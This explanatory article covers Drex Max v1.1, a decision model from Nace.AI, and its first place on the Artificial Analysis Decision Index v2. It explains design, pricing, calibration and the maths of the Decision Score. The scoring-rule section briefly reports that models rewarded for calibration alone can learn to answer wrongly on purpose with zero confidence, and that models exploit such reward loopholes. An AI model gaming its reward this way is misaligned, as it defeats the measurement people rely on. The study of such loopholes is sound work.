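# Drex Max v1.1 and first place on the Artificial Analysis Decision Index

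## What was announced and what a decision model is

Drex Max v1.1, an AI model from the company Nace.AI, is a decision model. The user gives a decision model a question and a fixed list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. Companies use these models for small, repeated choices inside their software, such as which team should handle a complaint. On 8 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released version 2 of its Decision Index, a weighted average of six tests of decision models on a scale from 0 to 100. Drex Max v1.1 came first among decision models, with a score of 73.

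The claim of first place rests on the article in which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the new version, which says that Drex Max "narrowly leads among decision models". Drex Max and GLiDE v1.2, from Fastino Labs, both have a published score of 73, so the gap between them is less than a point. Mammoth 27B, from Base Labs, follows at 72. The restriction to decision models matters more than the narrow margin, because two of the ordinary language models, which generate text, scored higher on the same tests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 76, both at their "Max" setting. They are much slower and cost far more per task, which is why decision models have a separate category. By 7 December, a different model led a revised version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026).

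Artificial Analysis does not make models in this field. It presents itself as an independent provider of AI benchmarks, with work ranging from hourly performance tests of language model services to public votes on which model did better, and it sells market intelligence to businesses. The software developer Willison (2026), who has cited its scores for new models, also calls it independent. The 73 is therefore an outside measurement rather than a maker's claim about its own product. The score depends on which tests Artificial Analysis picked and how it weighted them, and slightly different weights could well have produced a different winner because three models scored within roughly a point of each other.

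### A support ticket with three questions

The index's web page gives an example of what these models do. A customer tells a support desk that payouts have failed for three days, the rent is due tomorrow, and this is unacceptable. Artificial Analysis attaches three questions to the message, asking which team should get it, whether it is urgent, and how upset the customer is. Each question comes with its permitted answers, and the decision model returns a probability for every permitted answer in a single call. The table compares that output with what a language model would give for the same ticket. The answers are from the example, but the percentages are invented here for illustration.

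| Question | Kind of question | Decision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team? | Choice | Billing 80%, Technical 15%, Account 5% | "Billing" |
| Urgent? | Yes/no | Yes 97%, No 3% | "Yes" |
| How upset? | Score | Calm 2%, Frustrated 38%, Angry 60% | "Angry" |

Both models reach the same three answers. The decision model's output also shows that the second answer is close to certain and the third is not, and a program can use that information directly. The language model outputs text, so other software has to find the answers in it.

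Developers can make this easier by asking a language model for its answers as JSON, a text format that programs can parse. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) starts with this approach for a similar ticket, from a customer who was charged twice for a subscription. It works, but the model still has to generate the whole JSON object one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the user pays for those tokens and waits for them. Decision models produce no output tokens, so their makers charge only for the input.

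However, a model that cannot generate text also cannot explain its decisions, as Wheatley (2026) points out in *AWS debuts Strands Decider 2B, a first lightweight decision model*. A support manager who wonders why the ticket went to Billing sees only the 80% figure. The quality of that figure is therefore important, and much of the later sections depends on it.

### How developers build one

Several open decision models began as language models. One is Strands Decider 2B, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released on 1 October 2026. The "2B" refers to its two billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026) presents it as a small open-source model for quick experiments and local development. *Strands Decider* (Brooker, 2026), an AWS engineer's account of the design, describes it as a modified language model based on Qwen3.5, a family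 of openly available models.

The modification comes at the end of the network. In a language model, most of the network turns the input into long lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. A last component, the language-model head, converts those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A decision model doesn't need to score a vocabulary, so its builders can replace that head with a much smaller one that gives a single score to each option on the user's list. Brooker, an AWS engineer, compared Strands Decider with experimental variants, one of which made this swap: "minus the LM head and plus our pointer head". A pointer head picks an item from the input rather than a token from the vocabulary.

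A standard formula called the softmax turns such scores into probabilities. The probability of option *i* is *e* raised to the power of its score, *s*ᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. If the head gives Billing 3.0, Technical 1.3 and Account 0.2, the exponentials are about 20.1, 3.7 and 1.2, which add up to 25.0. Dividing each by that total gives the 80%, 15% and 5% in the table. The probabilities always add up to 100%.

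A new head on its own would have to work with a network trained to continue text, so builders often adjust the network a little too. The usual way to do this with little compute is an adapter, most commonly LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For a layer with a 2,000 by 2,000 table of weights, or four million numbers, LoRA represents the correction as the product of two thin tables, say 2,000 by 16 and 16 by 2,000. Together these hold 64,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original.

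Brooker does not mention an adapter for Strands Decider, but other small projects say they use one. *BranchOne* (Demir, 2026), a developer's account of a home-made decision model, describes a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, LoRA adapters and a small scoring head. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* is an adapter for a larger Qwen3.5 model, so users load the original model first and then add the adapter. Specialising a model need not take much data. AIML-VU trained the adapter for its biomedical model, *Qwen3.5-4B-LT-med*, on 20,000 example decisions in English.

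The designs differ in how the options pass through the network. BranchOne processes each option separately, running the situation and the question through the network again with each candidate answer. *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (Faisal, 2026) reports on the five larger and smaller successors that AWS released on 23 November. It describes a model that scores up to 255 options in one forward pass (one run of the input through the network). A language model needs a forward pass for every token it generates, which accounts for most of the difference in speed.

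It is not settled whether a language model is the best starting point. Language models are mostly decoders, which represent each token using only the tokens before it. The older alternative is an encoder, which uses the text on both sides, and developers have long preferred encoders for sorting text into categories. After the release, several people asked Brooker why AWS had not used one. Brooker compared Strands Decider with four other designs, the most interesting of which was an encoder with 2.6 billion parameters that could process several questions in parallel. On JevBench, one of the two benchmarks, the encoder was very slightly more accurate, by less than Strands Decider's variation from run to run, and its probabilities were slightly worse. It was also faster, taking a median of about 35 milliseconds, compared with 65 for Strands Decider.

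The encoder's speed advantage shrank as the inputs grew longer. Its 26 layers use full attention, which compares every token with every other, so the computation required rises with the square of the input's length. Three quarters of the layers in Strands Decider use a different mechanism, whose computation rises only in proportion to length. The encoder seems the better choice for a two-line support ticket, but perhaps not for a long contract. Brooker, who claims no deep expertise in building models, calls the experiment "hopelessly confounded" because the designs differed in their base models and training as well as their architecture. That seems right, so the experiment doesn't settle which design is better at this size.

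### What a fixed list of answers prevents

Besides speed, another reason to give up text is that generated text can go wrong in ways that a choice from a list cannot. *A model that cannot say the wrong word* (Gubsky, 2026) gives an example from loomcycle, software for AI agents. One step used a language model to rank passages from a document search by relevance. The model wrote the new order in a sentence, which occasionally included the number of a passage that was not on the list or came with commentary that the software had to strip out. Sometimes the model summarised the passages and gave no order at all. These failures were rare, but over a long run they happened often enough to cause trouble.

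A decision model cannot fail in any of these ways, because it can only produce probabilities for the options it was given. When Gubsky switched to one, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five rose from 0.588 to 0.740 on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, and the step took about a third as long. Gubsky was testing his own product on a single benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. Even though the model could not name a passage outside the list, about a quarter of the relevant passages still failed to reach the top five.

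A model can also choose wrongly because the right option isn't on the list. In one of Demir's examples, a customer's parcel arrived with a broken item inside, and the options are to arrange a replacement, track a missing parcel or send a receipt. Replacement is plainly right. If the customer had asked for a refund instead, no option would fit, but the softmax would still divide 100% of the probability among the three. The answer would be correctly formatted but wrong. Whoever writes the list can add "none of these" or "I don't know", and two of the index's tests measure whether models choose it when they should. Demir thinks users can't judge whether a decision is good from its tidy output format.

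### Confidence, calibration and threshold

A model's answers can still be wrong, so the user needs a way to tell which ones to trust. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. In the ticket example, the confidence is 80% for the team, 97% for urgency and 60% for the customer's mood.

A company that runs a support desk would typically set a confidence threshold above which the software acts on its answer. Below the threshold, the question goes to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. With the threshold at 75%, the software sends the ticket to Billing and marks it urgent, and somebody else judges the mood. At 90%, a person also has to choose the team. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Sending a complaint to the wrong team wastes a few minutes, but refunding the wrong customer is worse, so a careful company would require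 more confidence before letting software issue refunds.

All of this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose a model routes a thousand tickets at 95% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 50 of them go to the wrong team, and the company can plan for that. If it is right only 80% of the time at that level, 200 go to the wrong team. Nobody checks them because they are all above a threshold of 90%, so the company would find out about the errors from its customers.

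A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, and vice versa. Suppose three teams each receive a third of all tickets, and a model ignores the message and gives every team a probability of 33%. It will be right about a third of the time, which matches its stated confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. A sensible measure has to reward both qualities, and Artificial Analysis designed the Decision Score in version 2 of the index to do this.

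Good calibration on someone else's test doesn't guarantee good calibration on a company's own tickets. Gubsky advises developers to measure a model's probabilities on their own task before they let a threshold control anything. Gubsky also warns that probabilities in loomcycle are comparable only within a single answer, so an 80% on one request may not mean the same as an 80% on the next. This is a serious problem for anyone planning to use a fixed threshold, which requires probabilities to be comparable across requests.

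### How the category arose in autumn 2026

Decision models had existed for some time before they attracted much notice. Wheatley traces the attention to mid-September 2026, when the startup TypeSafe AI came out of stealth with $40 million in funding and released Jev, a model designed to make quick, structured decisions that other software could use directly. TypeSafe and AWS both call such models "system one", after the fast, instinctive kind of human thinking.

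Others followed within weeks. AWS released Strands Decider on 1 October. Its team believed that Jev's parallel outputs made it weaker on complex tasks. By 7 October OpenAI had a Decisions API, which lets programs send questions of this kind to an OpenAI model, and *How to use the OpenAI Decisions API with Strands Agents* (ElizabethFue12) explained how to connect it to AWS's tools. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026), also published on 7 October, compared eight decision models on jobs such as detecting false statements in AI output and choosing where an agent should send a request.

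Some early uses resemble the support ticket example above. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two Amazon engineers replaced a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a decision model in the company's very large internal ticketing system. Faisal reports the ticketing team's estimate that this cut the cost of labelling tickets by 98%. Both the account and the figure come from Amazon, which makes the decision model, and they concern one narrow task. Still, a saving that large explains why so many companies entered the field so quickly.

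Artificial Analysis had reached the second version of its index less than eight weeks after Jev appeared. The chart for version 2.1 covers models from thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and much smaller firms such as Nace.AI.

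## Nace.AI and Drex Max: design, price and speed

Nace.AI is a startup in Palo Alto, California, that sells AI for finance, audit and compliance work. In May 2026 it announced a $21.5 million seed round led by the venture firm Walden Catalyst. That is about half of what TypeSafe AI had raised when it released Jev, and far less than the budgets of Google and OpenAI, which also make decision models.

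*Nace.AI Secures $21.5M to Build a Metamodel That Autonomously Runs Enterprise Workflows* (2026) announced a product launch along with the funding. Customers upload unsorted files, such as financial histories and legal documents, and more than 100 specialised AI agents turn them into audits, risk assessments and similar reports. Human experts then check the results. Nace.AI markets this as a 90/10 model, in which software does 90% of the work and people do the last 10%. The split is best read as a slogan, because the company offers no measurement to support it.

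The Executive Brief's *Nace's 90/10 agent split runs on demand hypernetwork adapters* describes the 90% as an outcome rather than a setting, because it depends on how few results the software has to hand back to a person. On that reading, the software has to identify which of its results are doubtful. A well-calibrated decision model would help with this, so it makes sense that a company in this business would build one.

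Nace.AI's first product was NAVI, an AI agent for audit and compliance. *In the Zone* (Brooks and Wang, 2025) describes how Mountain America Credit Union uses NAVI to check loan applications against the lender's policies and the relevant regulations. Brooks and Wang work for .406 Ventures, which invested in Nace.AI. According to .406 Ventures, the founders include Dos Baha, the chief executive; Zhanibek Datbayev, who used to lead work on AI infrastructure at Meta; and Sudha Valluru, who had previously started three companies.

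### The MetaModel

Nace.AI's main technical idea is the MetaModel, a system that generates small models for particular tasks from a company's own policies. Suppose a lender wants a model to check applications against its credit policy. It could fine-tune a model by training it further on examples, but it would have to repeat this whenever the policy changed. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. The lender could instead put the relevant parts of the policy in each prompt, but it would then pay for those tokens with every application, and the search that selects the passages might miss an important one.

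The MetaModel is supposed to avoid both problems with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the policy as input and produces an adapter, so developers don't have to train one. In the LoRA example above, it would compute all 64,000 numbers directly from the text. When the policy changes, the lender runs the hypernetwork again to get a new adapter. Brooks and Wang say that making a custom model takes "minutes" and that people without technical training can do it.

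The claims about how well this works for customers come mostly from the company itself. IT Digest's *Nace.AI Emerges from Stealth with MetaModel* reprints the launch announcement, in which the company gives MetaModel 1 a score of 0.8709 for following instructions, compared with 0.7758 for GPT-4o, 0.6110 for o3-mini and 0.5413 for DeepSeek-V3, all much larger language models. The company doesn't name the test in the announcement, and it attributes some of the larger models' losses to formatting errors, which may have had little to do with their judgement. The comparison was weak evidence from the start, and the larger models are now old.

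Nace.AI has also published research on the method. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) tested whether a hypernetwork can put facts into a language model and how this changes with size. All three work at Nace.AI, and Saparov is also at Purdue University. They took facts from Wikidata5M, a public database, and chained up to four of them into a question. For example, one question was where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born.

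During training, the hypernetwork received a set of facts, only one of which helped answer a given question, and produced an adapter for a language model that then tried to answer it. The researchers used the errors to update only the hypernetwork and kept the language model's own weights fixed. They varied the hypernetwork's size from 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tested it on facts outside the training data, and on philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which they had left out of training entirely.

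Performance improved with size in a broadly predictable way. On the three unfamiliar subjects, the hypernetwork gained more from a larger language model than full fine-tuning or ordinary LoRA training did, but it gained slightly less on familiar subjects. Dhankhar and colleagues also found that enlarging the language model helped substantially more than enlarging the hypernetwork, a somewhat inconvenient result for Nace.AI, which sells small models.

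The paper shows that Nace.AI has expertise in hypernetworks, but it doesn't test the product. The facts came from an encyclopedic database rather than a company's rules. The paper also covers adapters that stay fixed after training and explicitly excludes the kind Nace.AI offers its customers, which a hypernetwork makes on demand for new material.

Evidence from elsewhere on hypernetworks is mixed. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* reports that its hypernetwork can adapt a model to a new task from a plain description in less than a second. Kumar's *Meta-Tool* tested ways to get a small language model to use software tools. It compared a hypernetwork of 227.8 million parameters with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, on four benchmarks. Kumar describes the central finding about the hypernetwork as a "well-supported negative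 result". The method may work for only some kinds of task. The Executive Brief also cites research in which adapters from a hypernetwork were not automatically better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, which would matter for a decision model built this way.

### What is public about Drex Max

Neither Nace.AI's funding announcements nor Artificial Analysis' article describes Drex Max as a product of the MetaModel, and there are some reasons to doubt that it is. The MetaModel makes a separate model for each customer and task, whereas Artificial Analysis ran a single model on six very different tests. Nace.AI also promises a reasoning trace with every result from its agents, but a decision model writes no text, so Drex Max could at most be one component of such an agent. Still, several open decision models consist of a language model with an adapter, and hypernetworks produce adapters, so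 Nace.AI could have used a hypernetwork to make Drex Max.

Little else about the design is public. Artificial Analysis gives no size, base model, context length (the longest input a model accepts) or training data for Drex Max. The Drex line doesn't appear in the May announcement. The version number implies an earlier release, and "Max" suggests smaller models in the line, but the article covers only Drex Max v1.1. AWS, by contrast, published the base model and much of the design of Strands Decider. For an auditor with long contracts to check, the missing context length is the most inconvenient gap. Drex Max must accept at least about 9,000 tokens, because it processed inputs of that length in the index's document test.

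It is also unclear how a customer would get access. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues services for developers, lists no decision model in its profile *Nace Ai*, which was current on 17 October 2026, about three weeks before version 2 of the index. The main service listed is Nace Document Intelligence, which converts documents to clean text, sorts their contents into categories and extracts values along with their position on the page. Nace.AI may have opened access to Drex Max later, and the model must have had a list price by November, because Artificial Analysis used one to calculate its costs.

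Nace.AI's document service may explain Drex Max's good result. The company earns its money by sorting documents and extracting values from them, and a test of these skills makes up 30% of the index. Nace.AI may well have trained Drex Max on similar material, though it hasn't said so.

### The cost of a million tasks

Artificial Analysis calculates the index's cost per 1M tasks from the average cost of one task in each of the six tests, at current token prices. It averages the six figures using the same weights as for the scores, then multiplies the result by a million. For language models, the cost includes the tokens they generate. The costs for version 2 are below.

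| Model | Cost per 1M tasks | Relative to Drex Max |
|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | $14 | 0.14 |
| Decider v1.2 | $68 | 0.67 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | $102 | 1 |
| Decider Flash v1.2 | $196 | 1.9 |
| GLiDE v1.2 | $780 | 7.6 |
| Clef | $859 | 8.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | $1,530 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | $6,240 | 61 |

The two Decider models are from Perplexity and are unrelated to AWS's Strands Decider despite the shared name. Clef costs more than 60 times as much as Celeris, so decision models are cheap only compared with language models, and Clef is not much cheaper than those.

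Whether the price differences matter depends on volume. A firm that makes 10,000 such decisions a month would pay about $1 for Drex Max, $8 for GLiDE and $15 for GPT-6 Luna. It should probably ignore price and choose the most reliable model. At 100 million decisions a month, the firm would pay $10,200, $78,000 and $153,000, respectively.

The average task in the index is also larger than many real ones. A short support ticket with its three questions might be 300 tokens long, and processing a million such tickets would cost about $9 at Drex Max's apparent price of $0.03 per million tokens.

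### Why GLiDE costs nearly eight times as much

GLiDE's price per token is only a third higher than Drex Max's. Most of the difference in cost comes from how the two companies bill for a document with several questions. Drex Max takes the document and all its questions together, and Nace.AI charges for the document once. GLiDE evaluates each question in a separate pass, and Fastino Labs charges for the whole document each time. In the index's document test, which asks 15 questions about every document, Artificial Analysis counted about 9,000 input tokens per task for Drex Max and about 63,000 for GLiDE.

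GLiDE's list price is $0.04 per million tokens, so a million documents cost 63,000 × $0.04 = $2,520. The document test has a weight of 30%, so it contributes 30% of $2,520, or $756, of GLiDE's $780. The other five tests, which make up 70% of the index, contribute about $24.

Drex Max's price is inferred, because Artificial Analysis says only that GLiDE's is 33% higher. This implies about $0.03 per million tokens. A million documents would then cost 9,000 × $0.03 = $270, and the weighted share of that is $81 of the $102 total. The remaining $21 is close to GLiDE's $24, as expected if the two models use similar numbers of tokens on the other tests.

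The $0.03 price also fits the other published figures. At $0.04, the document test alone would cost $108, more than Drex Max's entire cost. Decider v1.2 bills the same way as Drex Max and costs two thirds as much, which suggests a price of $0.02. Decider Flash has half that token price but, like GLiDE, bills for every question. At $0.01, its document test comes to $189 of the published $196. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) gives a typical price for decision models of $0.01 to $0.10 per million input tokens, so Drex Max is towards the cheap end.

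Perplexity's two models also show that a lower token price can lead to a higher total cost. Decider Flash costs half as much per token as the other model, but nearly three times as much for the index's mix of tasks.

GLiDE reads the document 15 times but uses only seven times as many tokens as Drex Max, because the questions and their lists of answers also take up tokens, and both models process those only once. Each GLiDE pass contains the document and one question, and comes to 63,000 ÷ 15 = 4,200 tokens. Drex Max's 9,000 tokens contain the same document and 14 more questions. Those 14 questions therefore take up 4,800 tokens, or about 340 each, which leaves roughly 3,860 for the document. This assumes that both models split text into tokens the same way, so the numbers are approximate.

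With these estimates, one can work out what a million documents would cost with fewer questions.

| Questions per document | Drex Max v1.1 | GLiDE v1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $126 | $168 |
| 5 | $167 | $840 |
| 15 | $270 | $2,520 |

GLiDE would cost only a third more than Drex Max for a company that asks one question about each document, such as a support desk that only wants to know where to send each message. The cost gap in the index is eightfold because the index gives a lot of weight to a test with many questions per document. An auditor who checks each invoice against a dozen rules would see a similar gap.

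### The Pareto frontier

Artificial Analysis plots each model's score against its cost and draws a line through the models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both cheaper and better. Among decision models, Celeris-1.1 Decision, Decider v1.2 and Drex Max v1.1 are on it, while GLiDE and Clef are not. Drex Max scores a fraction of a point higher than GLiDE and costs much less. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 extend the line to higher scores.

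A place on the frontier can be less of an achievement than it sounds, because the cheapest model is always on it regardless of score, and so is the highest-scoring model regardless of price. Drex Max has the highest score, so it would have been on the frontier for decision models even at $5,000 per million tasks. Its actual price counts more in its favour, at only $34 more than that of Decider v1.2.

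Drex Max's position on cost is also more secure than its first place, so "the best decision model for about $100 per million tasks" is a safer description than "the best decision model". If GLiDE had scored slightly higher and taken first place, it would have joined the frontier, but Drex Max would have stayed there as the best model at its price. The same is true of Mammoth 27B. Artificial Analysis doesn't give Mammoth's cost in the article, but it must be higher than Drex Max's, or Mammoth would be on the frontier. To take Drex Max off the frontier, a cheaper model would have to match its score, and every cheaper model was more than a point behind.

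### Time per task

Drex Max took an average of 275 milliseconds per task. GPT-6 Luna took 11.34 seconds at its "Max" setting, about 40 times as long, and Claude Haiku 5.5 took 32.65 seconds. But Drex Max is rather slow compared with other decision models. Celeris-1.1 Decision took 56 milliseconds, Elephant 9B (also from Base Labs) took 70 milliseconds, and Jev 1.14 took 92 milliseconds. Artificial Analysis describes Mammoth 27B as 118 times faster than GPT-6 Luna, which works out at about 96 milliseconds.

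A person waiting for a single answer would hardly notice the difference between 96 and 275 milliseconds, but it adds up when software makes many decisions in a row and each depends on the one before. Fifty such decisions would take about 5 seconds with Mammoth, 14 with Drex Max and nine and a half minutes with GPT-6 Luna. For such work, Mammoth may be the better choice despite scoring a point less, if its cost is acceptable.

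The time is also weak evidence of Drex Max's size. If the numbers in their names are parameter counts in billions, Mammoth is three times the size of Elephant but takes only about a third longer. Drex Max could be slower because it is larger, but slower servers or a longer network connection to the tester would have the same effect.

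## How the Decision Score is calculated

Five of the six tests in the Decision Index use the same measure, the Decision Score. The sixth tests consistency and has a measure of its own. For each question, Artificial Analysis takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and calculates

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the model's confidence as a fraction (0.8 for 80%), and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

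| Confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92 | 32 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

A right answer scores at least 50, and a wrong one at most 50. Higher confidence raises the score if the answer is right and lowers it by more if the answer is wrong. For example, going from 60% to 90% confidence adds 7.5 points to a right answer and takes 22.5 from a wrong one. That increase raises the average score only if the model is right more than three times out of four.

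The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. The average of *c* is the model's accuracy, and the average of (*p* − *c*)² is its Brier score, so the result is

50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and its Decision Score is 50 × (1 + 0.8 − 0.16) = 82. If it assigned 100% confidence to every answer with the same accuracy, its Brier score would be 0.20 and its Decision Score would be 80. Any model that always assigns 100% confidence gets a Decision Score equal to its accuracy in per cent.

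### Brier's original score

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Many grading schemes tempted forecasters to predict something they didn't believe, because it was easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would do. To avoid this, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed having forecasters give probabilities and grading them on the squared errors. In a worked example with ten forecasts of rain, the forecaster scored 0.19, where lower is better. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

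Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. The Brier score used in the Decision Score counts only the probability of the chosen answer and runs from 0 to 1. On a yes/no question, the original is always twice the index's version. With three or more options, the two can differ by more than scale.

In the earlier support ticket example, the model gave Billing 80%, Technical 15% and Account 5%. If the ticket belonged with the technical team, Brier's original score is 0.8² + 0.85² + 0.05² = 1.365. If it belonged with the account team, the score is 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.95² = 1.565. The index's version gives 0.64 in both cases because it does not depend on how the model divided the remaining 20%. That is reasonable if the software acts only on the top answer. However, the Decision Score gives no credit for a good second guess, which would matter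 to a company that shows its staff the two most likely teams.

Other benchmarks also use the narrower version. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has language models choose one answer to each four-option question and give a probability for it, then calculates the Brier score using only that probability.

### The average over all thresholds

The Decision Score is the sum of two measures. Artificial Analysis describes this sum as the average payoff from using the model across all possible thresholds.

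To see how a threshold relates to a payoff, suppose an employee spends $1 worth of time routing a ticket, and a ticket sent to the wrong team costs the company $10. Compared with using the employee, letting the software act saves $1 if its answer is right and loses $9 if it is wrong, which is the $10 mistake less the $1 saved. If the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9 = 0. The company should therefore set its threshold at 90% and let the software act only when the chance is higher.

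At a threshold of *t*, the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one are in the ratio 1 − *t* to *t*, and the index scores answers in the same ratio. If the software acts on an answer, it gains 2(1 − *t*) points when the answer is right and loses 2*t* when it is wrong. A question passed to someone else scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer gains 0.2 points and a wrong one loses 1.8. At 50%, the gain and loss are both 1. The factor of 2 only sets the scale.

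Now take one answer with confidence *p* and average its payoff over all values of *t* from 0 to 1. The software acts only when *t* is below *p*, and the payoff is 0 everywhere else, so it is enough to add up the payoffs between 0 and *p*. For a right answer, the total is

∫₀ᵖ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2*p* − *p*² = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

and for a wrong answer it is

−∫₀ᵖ 2*t* d*t* = −*p*²

Both results equal *c* − (*p* − *c*)², the first with *c* = 1 and the second with *c* = 0. This average payoff lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and multiplying by 50 gives the formula above, with a score between 0 and 100.

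For the ticket that the model sent to Billing at 80%, the average payoff is 0.96 if Billing was right, which gives a score of 98. If Billing was wrong, the average payoff is −0.64, which gives a score of 18.

### Why honest confidence scores best

A model's developer might hope to raise its score by making it sound more certain, or more cautious, than it should be. On average, neither works. Let *q* be the true chance that an answer is right. The expected payoff is then

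*q*(1 − (1 − *p*)²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

and the expected Decision Score is 50 × (1 + *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²). The stated confidence *p* appears only in the last term, which can never help and which disappears when *p* = *q*. The expected score therefore peaks at honest confidence, where it is 50(1 + *q*²).

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 68 points. Reporting either 90% or 30% gives 63.5, because overestimating and underestimating the probability by the same amount lower the expected score equally.

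Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and as strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Brier's original score is strictly proper. The Decision Score is proper but not strictly proper when there are three or more options, because a model can divide the leftover probability among the losing options in any way without changing its score.

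The linear score, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, is one intuitive scoring rule that is not proper. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 60% chance can expect to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by reporting 60%, but 0.6 by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the linear score despite its appeal.

The Decision Score adds accuracy to the Brier score because, although the Brier score is proper on its own, a model can get a perfect one by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. In the index's document test, the model's confidence in a document is the product of its 15 answer probabilities, which can come close to zero. A model that failed every document with almost no confidence would have a nearly perfect Brier score.

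Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, faced the same problem when they trained a language model to state its confidence. Earlier researchers had rewarded models for calibration alone, which can teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues used the reward *c* − (*p* − *c*)², which is the Decision Score before rescaling. They proved that the expected reward is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and reports its true chance of being right, *q*. The expected reward for honest confidence is *q*², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

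The proof doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. Log loss, a common measure in training, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If log loss replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would score 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied rewards in which the bonus for a right answer varies with confidence, and found that models do exploit such loopholes on practical datasets.

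Damani and colleagues' results also suggest how much calibration can add to a score. They trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The version trained only to be right had an accuracy of 63.0% and a Brier score of 0.37, about what it would get by claiming certainty every time. The version trained with the combined reward had an accuracy of 62.1% and a Brier score of 0.21. Their Decision Scores would be 63 and 71. A developer could therefore gain several points on the index without making a model more accurate, and users who rely on thresholds would benefit.

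The model's calibration may not carry over fully to other material, however. On six datasets it hadn't trained on, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.03 on the familiar questions. The 0.21 gap was still far smaller than the 0.46 gap for the version trained only to be right.

The penalty for moderate overconfidence is also small. The model in the earlier example, which was right only 80% of the time at 95% confidence, has an expected Decision Score of 80.9. A calibrated model with the same accuracy would get 82. A difference of about one point can hide a serious problem for a company with a fixed threshold, and it can also decide which model comes first in a ranking where the top three are about a point apart.

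### What a score of 73 means

An answer with no chance of being right still has an expected score of 50 if the model reports zero confidence. This fits the threshold reading, because a model that always reports zero confidence passes every question on and produces no gain or loss.

On many questions, guessing scores even higher. A model that guesses among four options at 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* uses as its baseline for random guessing. With 25% accuracy, its Decision Score is 53. On a yes/no question, a coin flip at 50% confidence gets 62.5. An "I don't know" option can bring the score for guessing back towards 50, since any probability the model puts on that option lowers *p*.

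Three very different models could therefore each score 73 on one of these tests, and the score doesn't mean that a model was right 73% of the time.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Brier score | Decision Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims certainty on every question | 73% | 0.27 | 73 |
| Reports 68% on every question and is well calibrated | 68% | 0.22 | 73 |
| Is certain and right on 46% of questions, and reports 0% on the rest | 46% | 0 | 73 |

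The last of these would be the most useful to many companies, even though it is the least accurate, because they could let it handle 46% of the work unsupervised and give the rest to people. With the other two, they couldn't tell the good answers from the bad.

Drex Max's overall score of 73 includes the consistency test, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone. On the index's accuracy measures, Drex Max averages 58, slightly less than GLiDE.

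Weather forecasters often deal with a high floor by using a skill score, which measures how much of the distance from a reference score to a perfect score a forecast covers. With 50 as the reference, a score of 73 covers 46% of that distance, and Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 77 covers 54%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap looks larger than on the published scale.

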